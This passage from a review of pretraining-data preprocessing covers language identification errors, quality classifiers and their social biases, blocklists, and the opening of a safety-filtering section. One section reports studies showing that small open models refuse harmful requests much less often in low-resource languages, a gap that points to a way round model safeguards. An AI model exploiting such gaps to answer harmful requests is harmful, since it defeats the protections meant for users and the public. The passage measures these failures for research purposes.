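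Newer classifiers have not solved the problem. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 with GlotLID, a fastText-style classifier with about 1,880 labels, and asked native speakers to check 2,000 documents in each of three corpora. They then applied their own word filter, which keeps a document if it contains a word that occurs in the assigned language at least 85% of the time, or if its web address points to that language.

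| Corpus | Precision before the word filter | Precision after | Correct documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

Even after filtering, about 24 of every 25 documents in the Moroccan Arabic corpus were not in Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

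Contaminated reference text can also keep filters from catching such errors. The pipeline labelled 2 terabytes of mostly English and German text as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and very little presence on the web. A filter that required common Dagbani words removed hardly any of this text, because its word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contains many articles copied untranslated from English. After Penedo and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the same filter removed over 99%.

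### Testing classifiers on web text

Developers have mostly tested classifiers on clean text, such as translated encyclopedia sentences, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Bible. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built the test set in *CommonLID* from web text. More than 80 volunteers read documents from Common Crawl and from MADLAD-400, an existing multilingual corpus, and highlighted the parts written in languages they knew. The test set has 373,230 labelled lines in 109 language varieties. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, while 31 varieties have fewer than 100 each, including four with only one.

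Ortiz Suarez and colleagues then ran eight classifiers on these lines and on older test sets. The numbers below are F1 scores, averaged so that every language counts equally. Every column except the last includes only languages that the classifier can output.

| Classifier | Encyclopedia sentences | Declaration of Human Rights | Bible | Social media | Web lines (languages covered) | Web lines, with uncovered languages as zero |
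|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 84.4 | 93.0 | 85.8 | 68.6 (96) | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 81.7 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 (68) | 49.5 |
| fastText (Meta's translation project) | 92.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 84.9 | 72.6 (74) | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 44.6 | 88.7 | 68.0 (76) | 47.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 78.2 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 57.8 (86) | 46.4 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 95.9 | 52.1 | 66.4 | 61.3 (70) | 39.3 |
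| CLD3 | 71.5 | 54.4 | 42.8 | 75.7 | 66.2 (55) | 34.3 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 98.0 (one language) | 43.5 (23) | 9.2 |

Some of the high scores on clean text reflect overlap with the training data. pyFranc was trained on translations of the Declaration, and GlotLID's training data for many of its rarer languages came almost entirely from Bibles. CLD2, a Google classifier from 2013 trained on web pages, has the best score on web lines, but only for the 68 varieties it covers. With all the test sets pooled, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7 on 76 languages that every classifier except AfroLID covers. On the African languages that GlotLID, AfroLID and FUN-LangID all cover, they scored 88.7, 71.8 and 73.5 respectively. *CommonLID Update* (Burchell, 2026) describes a public leaderboard with results for individual languages.

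The drop in scores from clean text to web lines overstates the effect of web text. The columns cover different sets of languages, and a variety with only one test line scores zero after one mistake. Some lines also have more than one valid label. Volunteers disagreed mostly over whether to call a line Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic or a regional variety such as Egyptian. The test set keeps a copy of the line under each label, so a classifier that outputs one label must get the other copy wrong.

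Other errors are clearly the classifier's. GlotLID labelled a row of English football tags as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Spanish listing for a pepper mill as Finnish. In one published example, though, the human label looks wrong. A headline about religious freedom in China has the human label Uzbek, but GlotLID labelled it Uyghur, and the spelling is that of Uyghur in Latin letters.

The main limitation of the test set, which Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used existing classifiers to select the documents. A random sample of the web would have contained almost nothing in most of these languages, so the team found candidates with fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID. Volunteers never saw pages that all three classifiers missed, and the sample leans toward the kinds of text those classifiers already handle. The same three were also among the eight classifiers tested.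 Real recall on rare languages is therefore probably lower than these scores suggest.

Even taken at face value, the best results do not solve the base-rate problem. GlotLID's average false-positive rate on the pooled test sets was 0.006% across 1,351 languages. In the earlier example of 10 million documents, that rate would add 600 misidentified documents to the 95 correctly identified ones, for a precision of 14%. Precision would be lower for languages with a much larger relative and higher for languages with their own script.

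### Languages missing from the list

*AFROSCOPE* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026) points out that when a pipeline keeps text in a language its classifier has no label for, it often labels the text as a closely related language. Most of the text that Caswell and colleagues' classifier labelled as Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the classifier had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. GlotLID reduces such errors by treating each script of a language separately and including labels for unsupported scripts and common kinds of junk.

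Kwon and colleagues assembled training data for 640 African languages, compared with 523 in GlotLID's data, and trained the same neural classifier, Serengeti, on each dataset. On their own test set, F1 was 69.2 with GlotLID's data and 95.8 with the new data. That test set covers all 640 languages and comes from the same sources as the new training data, so it favors the longer list. On outside tests, F1 rose only from 72.8 to 74.6 on the Declaration of Human Rights and fell from 75.6 to 74.6 on a collection of stories. The 75.6 may be inflated, since 14% of the story sentences overlap with GlotLID's training data. A longer list lets a pipeline keep languages that it would otherwise lose, but these results don't show much improvement in accuracy on new kinds of text.

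General-purpose language models are not a good substitute for dedicated language identifiers such as GlotLID, even when cost doesn't matter. On a sample of Kwon and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4 and GlotLID scored 69.1. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 was close to GlotLID on widely spoken languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far behind on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

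### Scripture, dialects and mixed pages

For many languages, the only clean text for training a classifier is a Bible translation. Bible text makes up 73% of the African-language sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of those in AfroLID's. Kwon and colleagues reduced the share to 53.5% by sampling other sources more heavily. A classifier trained this way may recognize a language best when the text is religious, which would make religious text overrepresented in the corpus. In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairs get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

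It is unclear how much of that tilt the classifier causes. Some languages have little else on the web, and Penedo and colleagues name both this scarcity and the classifier as causes without separating their effects. *ConLID* (2025), a study of low-resource language identification, found that classifiers generalized worse to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for languages whose training text came from a single domain. However, several languages with only Bible text still scored fairly well, so Bible-only training doesn't by itself explain the failures. The amount of training text didn't explain them either.

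Dialects and close relatives cause a different kind of error, because the same sentence can belong to both languages. Caswell and colleagues give the example "Born August 28, 1991", which reads the same in English and Nigerian Pidgin. A distinctive word such as "wetin" (what) identifies Pidgin, but formal writing may contain no such words. Kwon and colleagues found that such confusions recur across test sets, for example between Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. They added a second classifier to choose within a group of similar languages when the first has low confidence. It raised average F1 on 30 such languages by 1.6 points, though scores for a few fell slightly.

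When the pipeline labels a dialect as the standard language, the text stays in the dataset, but nobody can count the dialect separately or give it more weight. The pipeline removes the text if the dialect lowers its confidence score below the threshold, and a blocklist may later remove some of the remaining dialect text.

Most pipelines give each document one label, which works badly for mixed-language pages such as the cawl recipe. If a pipeline also checks each sentence against that label, as Caswell and colleagues did, it deletes the Welsh lines and leaves an English page with gaps. Kwon and colleagues list mixed-language text as a limitation of their system, which also assumes one language per text. People in many places switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, so a corpus cleaned this way contains less switching than real writing does. Labelling each line but keeping the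 document whole would avoid the gaps, but would also keep some stray text in other languages.

### A threshold for each language

A single threshold treats languages unequally, because confidence scores run lower for a language with close relatives. Penedo and colleagues therefore computed one for each language from the scores X of all the documents that GlotLID had given that label:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median(X) − σ(X)}}

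where σ is the standard deviation. The rule takes the median score, subtracts one standard deviation and keeps the result between 0.3 and 0.9. For French it gives 0.82.

To test it, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, in nine languages and at several thresholds per language. The table shows average benchmark scores for five of the languages, rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

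| Language | Rule's threshold | Text removed near it | Score with no threshold | Score near the rule's threshold | Best score at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.88 | 5% | 14.9 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 15–20% | 14.4 | 14.4–14.8 | 15.1 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 20–25% | 9.7 | 9.3–9.5 | 9.8 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 64% | 8.8 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 10% | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

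Penedo and colleagues conclude that the rule gives a threshold in or near the best range for every language except Chinese and Hindi. Most of the score differences are too small to rank the thresholds that precisely. Raising the Arabic threshold from 0.883 to 0.900 removed only an extra 0.4% of the text, but the score rose by 0.7 points. In Turkish, the score fell from 10.9 to 9.3 and then rose to 11.5 as the threshold increased. With one model per setting, chance could easily explain differences of that size.

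The benefit of removing text was clearest for Swahili. The five models trained with up to 30% of the text removed scored between 8.7 and 9.7, and the three trained with half or more removed scored between 10.9 and 11.6. Much of the text that GlotLID had labelled as Swahili with low confidence was evidently bad training text. A fixed threshold of 0.7, as in mC4, would have removed more than the strictest trial, which removed 70%. For Hindi, the rule removed at least a fifth of the text with no sign of a benefit.

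The experiment's design also understates the harm of a strict threshold. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so discarding good text did no harm as long as enough remained. A developer who has very little text in a language would not have enough left after discarding some of it.

The rule is least trustworthy for the rarest languages, none of which were among the nine. It relies on the median and standard deviation of the scores of all documents with a given label. If 98% of the documents labelled as Gilaki are in another language, both statistics mostly reflect that other language. For corpora like these, having a native speaker check a few hundred documents and adding a word filter will probably help more than adjusting the threshold.

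### Effects on the finished model

The Swahili result is direct evidence that a choice at this step changes a model, because only the threshold varied. Penedo and colleagues also compared two classifiers by training a model on the documents that each one assigned to a language. Models trained on GlotLID's selections were better than those trained on selections from the older FT176 for languages with plenty of text, and slightly worse for languages with little. The researchers chose GlotLID anyway because it covers about ten times as many languages. Both experiments trained small models on a single language each and measured average benchmark scores.

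For larger multilingual models, the evidence is mostly correlational. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and compared their performance in each language with the amount of CC-100 text in that language. The rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.73 on two sets of sentences. Languages with more text on the web also tend to have more fine-tuning data and more related languages in the corpus, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, let alone the effect of language identification.

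Other effects are plausible but lack a direct test. A model normally doesn't see the language labels, so wrong labels do harm indirectly, by changing which documents it trains on and how often. If developers repeat text in rare languages to give it more weight, they also repeat any junk filed under those languages, such as English text labelled as Dagbani. If the classifier drops most informal Swahili, the model may write Swahili that sounds like scripture or an encyclopedia. Multilingual models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and mislabelled documents or documents with gaps might contribute to that. To test any of these effects, researchers would need to run an ablation that changes only the language labels and then examine what the model writes.

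### Refusals in thinly covered languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, mostly with data in English and a few other major languages. This training only partly carries over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and reports weaker safety behavior in languages with few resources. It lists uneven pretraining coverage as one cause, along with a shortage of safety data written by native speakers and the use of tests translated from English.

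*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured the gap in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. It tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10 | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7 | 78.9% |
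| Below 0.1% | 6 | 43.9% |

In the bottom group, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree. The gap between the top and bottom groups varied widely by model. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. Another language model judged which responses were refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample and tended to overcount refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

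All three models are small and date from 2024, and size appears to matter. In a study of 12 European languages, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also found that refusals did not carry over reliably from English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept most of its safe behavior, while smaller models did worse, especially in languages with less data. The rates Aziz and colleagues report should not be read as estimates for today's largest models.

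Neither experiment varied the pretraining corpus, so the link to language identification remains an inference. A language with a small share of Common Crawl usually has little safety data as well, and either shortage could weaken refusals. The shares are also uncertain because they come from automatic classifiers, and Caswell and colleagues advise treating such statistics with caution. A pipeline that loses most of a language's text could plausibly widen the gap. Restoring the text might not close it without safety training in that language, so developers need to test refusals in each language they intend to support.

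## Filtering for quality

A corpus sorted by language still contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and stray code. Developers remove such text with two kinds of filter. Hand-written rules check things a program can count, such as a page's length, punctuation and repetition. Quality classifiers are small models that score each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. Many pipelines apply the rules first, then a classifier. Developers use similar tools to filter out dangerous content.

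### Rules that count features

The developers of C4 relied on rules and used no quality classifier. They started from Common Crawl's snapshot of April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list the main rules:

- Delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark or has fewer than three words.
- Drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences or contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.
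- Drop a page if it contains any word on a blocklist.
- Drop a page unless a language classifier gives English a probability of at least 0.99.

On the page with the cawl recipe, the line rule would delete the menu, whose entries have no full stops, and the ingredients, because lines like "1½ kg of lamb" don't end in punctuation. The numbered steps would remain, so the model would train on instructions for a stew without the ingredient list. A poem would lose every line that doesn't end in punctuation.

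Later pipelines added a repetition rule. It splits a page into lines, paragraphs and short word sequences, and drops the page if too many of them are duplicates. Another rule requires at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "with". Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several filters on a random sample of Common Crawl text and measured how much was left:

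| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Common English words, alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition, alone | 45.3% |
| English classifier, alone | 28.2% |
| Full set of rules modelled on the RefinedWeb corpus | 13% |
| The same rules, then DCLM's deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% |

The filters overlap. The common-word rule, for example, also removes most text in other languages.

Rules take little compute to run, and a developer can read one and work out roughly what it will remove. But a punctuation rule can't separate a list of ingredients from a navigation menu. *FinerWeb-10BT* describes a finer method, in which GPT-4o mini labelled the lines of 20,000 web documents and a smaller model learned to apply the labels at scale. Such a model could in principle keep the ingredients and remove the menu, though it takes far more compute than a punctuation check.

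### What C4's blocklist removed

C4's blocklist began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs as well as words such as "sex" and "porn". Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining ones. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, which probably explains much of the difference.

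Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Mentions of a sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of a race or ethnicity. Among the removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Most pages in that small sample were the kind of text the developers wanted to remove, but the filter also removed many others, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

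Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a model fitted to 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely variety | Removed by the blocklist | Share of C4 afterward |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

A model trained on tweets may misclassify web pages, and it may also label informal writing about sex as a minority dialect, which would inflate the first two removal rates. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain despite some error of this kind.

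The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in C4. These figures imply that the dialect made up about 0.11% of pages before the blocklist was applied. Without the list, C4 would have kept nearly 200,000 more of these pages, but the dialect would still have been rare. The makeup of the web, the crawl and the other rules, including the strict threshold for English, must account for the rest. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all, and their results support that advice, but removing the blocklist alone would not have made the corpus representative.

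### Building a quality classifier

A classifier can judge a page by thousands of features at once, and developers don't have to write down what they are looking for. They build one in four steps:

1. They choose good examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. DCLM's developers used answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes, a set of AI-written instructions and responses.
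2. They train a small model to tell the good examples from random web pages. The model may work from word sequences, as fastText does, or from an embedding of the text.
3. They run the model on every page in the corpus. The score is the probability that the page belongs with the good examples.
4. They set a cutoff, either at a fixed score or at a fixed share of pages, such as the top 10%.

FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, differs in the first two steps. According to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data* (2025), Llama 3 70B graded sample pages for educational value, and a classifier built on a small embedding model learned to reproduce the grades. The grades run from 0 to 5, and the usual cutoff is 3. In the published data on Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page, the raw scores start at 2.52 and the rounded scores at 3, so the cutoff evidently applies after rounding. GPT-3's developers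 instead drew a random threshold for each page, which let some low-scoring pages through.

The choice of good examples largely decides which pages count as good. Suppose a developer is considering two sets of examples, encyclopedia articles and forum answers, and counts three words in each. These invented figures are occurrences per 10,000 words:

| Word | Random web pages | Encyclopedia | Forum answers |
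|---|---|---|---|
| century | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| because | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| you | 100 | 10 | 200 |

A very simple classifier divides a word's frequency in the good examples by its frequency in random pages. It multiplies these ratios for every occurrence of a counted word on a page to get R, and the page's score is R / (1 + R). If the good examples come from the encyclopedia, the ratio for "century" is 4, so a village history that uses the word twice has R = 4 × 4 = 16 and a score of 0.94. If the good examples are forum answers, the ratio is 0.5, so R = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the score is 0.20.

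| Page | Counted words | Score, encyclopedia | Score, forum answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village history | century, century | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Cawl recipe | century, you | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Why bread rises | because, because, you | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The two sets of examples rank the three pages in opposite orders. A developer who keeps one page in three would keep the village history with one set and the page about bread with the other. Neither score depends on whether the dates in the village history are correct.

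### Whose writing scored well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They then matched the schools to census data. In a regression on 968 schools, each of the following went with an average score about one percentage point higher, with the other factors held constant:

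- a county population that is 14 points more urban
- 17 points more adults with a college degree in the ZIP code
- a doubling of home values
- a quadrupling of school size

These effects are modest, and the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects add up, because the same places tend to be wealthy, urban and educated.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The school-level regression doesn't control for topic, so some of wealthy schools' advantage may come from what their students write about rather than how they write.

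The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those from unreliable sites. On 12,100 English-proficiency essays, the assigned question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grades did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw personal stories. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

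### The gains on benchmarks

Developers kept using quality classifiers because the resulting models did better on benchmarks. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) cites the best-known result for FineWeb-Edu: a model trained on 38 billion of its tokens performed about as well as one trained on 350 billion tokens that the classifier had not filtered. With equal amounts of training, the FineWeb-Edu model was clearly better. The classifier thus reduced the training tokens needed about ninefold, and running it takes little compute compared with training a large model. DCLM's far simpler fastText classifier also gave competitive results, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the DCLM corpus roughly matches Llama 3 8B.

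The approach also works outside English. Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of several languages and kept the top 10% or so of FineWeb2. Their 1-billion-parameter models needed as little as 15% of the training tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on ordinary FineWeb2. But the classifiers' examples of good text included MMLU questions, so the classifiers were partly selecting text that resembled the test. Messmer and colleagues also reported improvements on other benchmarks, which is better evidence of a general gain. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data* also reports better results from filtered Romanian text.

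### Why filtering helps

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation, which is that a classifier finds web pages like the good examples, and that a developer with enough good examples could train on those instead of the web. They built classifiers from five sets of good examples and trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus. Every share had enough text that no model had to repeat any.

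Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the cutoff became stricter. If the selected text had also come to resemble the good examples more closely, the models' loss on those examples should have fallen. For four of the five sets of good examples, it fell at first and then rose again. The exception was ARC-Easy itself. With OpenOrca (AI-written answers to instructions) and KnowledgePile (web pages rich in facts), the strictest filtering left models worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

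The formula for the score explains how this can happen. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and random pages gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where each p is the probability of finding such a page in that collection. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose chatty explanations make up 30% of the good examples and 30% of the web, while exam questions make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. An explanation scores 0.5 and an exam question 0.95. A strict cutoff keeps the exam questions and discards the explanations, even though explanations are fifteen times as common in the good set.

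Nait Saada and colleagues split KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest. The top group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, so the models improved on that benchmark while getting worse at predicting much of the text they were supposed to imitate. By contrast, a method that samples web pages to match the whole good set lowered both loss on the good examples and accuracy on the benchmark when used with OpenOrca.

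In a further experiment, a model trained on classifier-selected text scored 53.8%, while a model trained directly on the good set scored 50.1%. The good set was itself web text, the top 20% as ranked by an earlier classifier, so the experiment compared two rounds of filtering, and the second, stricter round did better. It did not compare filtered web pages with a carefully collected library of books.

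Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether one dataset is generally cleaner than another. A model trained on the cleaner dataset should predict the dirtier text at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier text. Cleaner training data mostly passed when they created the dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but text ranked by a quality classifier did not pass. They conclude that the classifier's scores measure style or subject more than quality.

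### Rewriting a page to raise its score

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects classifier scores. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

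| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that pass at 3 after originals scored 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia (Mixtral labels) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia (Nemotron labels) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives a figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

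Some of the increase may be deserved. Rewriting could make a page more useful for teaching by removing menus and reorganizing muddled text, and a language model asked to preserve information may still add some. The researchers also had three students grade each of 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so part of the error may come from the grades the classifier was trained on. But these documents were drawn from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

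The study shows that the filter's decisions depend on presentation, but it does not show how the extra pages would affect a language model, because it trained none. It also suggests that anyone who publishes web pages could deliberately get text past the filter by adopting an encyclopedic tone.

### When more computing favors less filtering

If text is plentiful, a developer can discard most of it and still have enough to train on. Mohri and colleagues studied the case where text is limited. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl containing between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and the models could train on the same text many times. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written text.

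On the smallest sample, the smallest model did better when trained on filtered text, and its unfiltered counterpart showed no sign of catching up. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. This is surprising because the test text was clean English and 72% of the unfiltered tokens had failed the English filter.

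Quantity explains part of it. DCLM's full pipeline left 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model of that size. But the harm from junk also shrank as models grew when Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random letters. When they added new web pages with the words shuffled, after about 11 billion tokens of training a 330-million-parameter model was better than it was without them. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn the junk separately from the rest, while in a small one the two compete for the same weights.

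False statements in clean prose would be harder to ignore. To see how common they are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio was similar or better in the other three subjects they checked.

The more text there is, the more computing it takes for no filter to win. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens of the Common Crawl pool behind DCLM, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would win at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and ten times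 what one forecast expects by 2030. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

so with four passes over the pool, 10³⁰ operations would imply a model of some 170 trillion parameters.

The estimate extends the trend from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, and the experiments didn't include later training or measure toxicity. For English at current scales, it gives developers no reason to stop filtering. It is more relevant to languages with only a few billion tokens of text, where developers can already train a large model on all of it several times. Strict filtering may do more harm than good for such a language, provided the text is in that language.

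### Blind spots measured in trained models

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each from C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, with the same training settings. No corpus was best at everything:

| Best corpus | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA (mostly school science) |
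| DCLM | SocialIQA (people's motives and reactions), SWAG (what happens next in a scene) |
| C4 | HellaSwag (how an everyday activity continues), PIQA (practical physical tasks) |

FineWeb-Edu also did worse than C4 on SocialIQA and SWAG. Selecting educational pages thus seems to make a model better at science questions and worse at everyday situations. But the three corpora also differ in extraction, deduplication and page dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. C4 was also filtered, using the rules and the blocklist.

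Kim and colleagues trace the pattern to vocabulary. They compare a corpus with a benchmark by the cross-entropy

H(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is that word's share of the corpus. The value is low when the words of the benchmark are common in the corpus. On all eight benchmarks, the corpus with the lower value gave the more accurate model.

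They then tested the link within a single corpus. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much each one brought the corpus's vocabulary closer to that of seven benchmarks, kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each version, with three random seeds. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter cutoff, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. Because only the selection of documents changed, this is strong evidence that a filter can raise scores on the benchmarks it targets without improving the model in general. An average over standard benchmarks is therefore a doubtful guide to where to set the cutoff.

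Overly strict cutoffs have also caused measured losses. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which aggressive filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made models worse on downstream tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues tested a classifier that used mathematical web pages as its good examples. As the cutoff became stricter, ARC-Easy accuracy rose and then fell, probably because the selected text had become too specialized.

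### American English by default

Models also tend to write American English unless asked for something else. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, followed this preference from training data to output, using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. The American form was more common in all six pretraining corpora they examined, four of which appear here:

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
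|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% |

The preference for American English continued at later stages. American forms made up 76% of the matches in 21 post-training datasets. Eight of the nine tokenizers used fewer tokens for American spellings, and all nine used fewer for American vocabulary. In a further test, all ten models assigned a higher loss to sentences with the British form, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models, including GPT-4o, to answer questions in "English", between 66% and 79% of the answers were classified as American. Asking GPT-4o for British English lowered its share of American answers from 79% to 45% on encyclopedic questions. The tool that classified the answers labels about 10% of British news passages as American, so some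 of the remaining 45% may be misclassified.

These measurements of finished models don't show that filtering caused the preference. Nayeem and Rafiei did not compare a corpus before and after a filter, and the web itself may be just as American. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 are hosted in the United States and about a thirtieth as many in India, although hosting is a poor guide to where authors live. The table suggests that a classifier could raise or lower the American share. Good examples from Wikipedia might lower it slightly, while examples from BookCorpus might raise it.

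C4's blocklist and GPT-3's classifier disfavored writing from some groups, but the claim that this makes models work less well for those groups is still an inference. Dodge and colleagues plausibly expect models trained on C4 to handle text from and about minorities poorly, but neither they nor Gururangan and colleagues trained models to measure such effects. The blocklist's effect would be fairly easy to test because Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without that filter. Researchers could train one model on each version, using the same number of tokens, and compare their loss on African American English and on pages about same-sex relationships.

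## Filtering for safety

Developers use safety filters to remove text so that a model won't learn a dangerous skill or pick up unwanted behavior. Quality filters also change what a model knows and how it writes, but largely by accident. Most developers say little about how they filter for safety. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, lists personal data and "not safe for work" content among the things removed, but gives no amounts or error rates. For a few filters, however, researchers have trained matching models with and without the removed text. Their results are some of the clearest evidence that a preprocessing choice can change safety-relevant behavior.

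### Removing a field of knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They did not test dangerous abilities directly. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts, as a proxy. Their filter has two stages:

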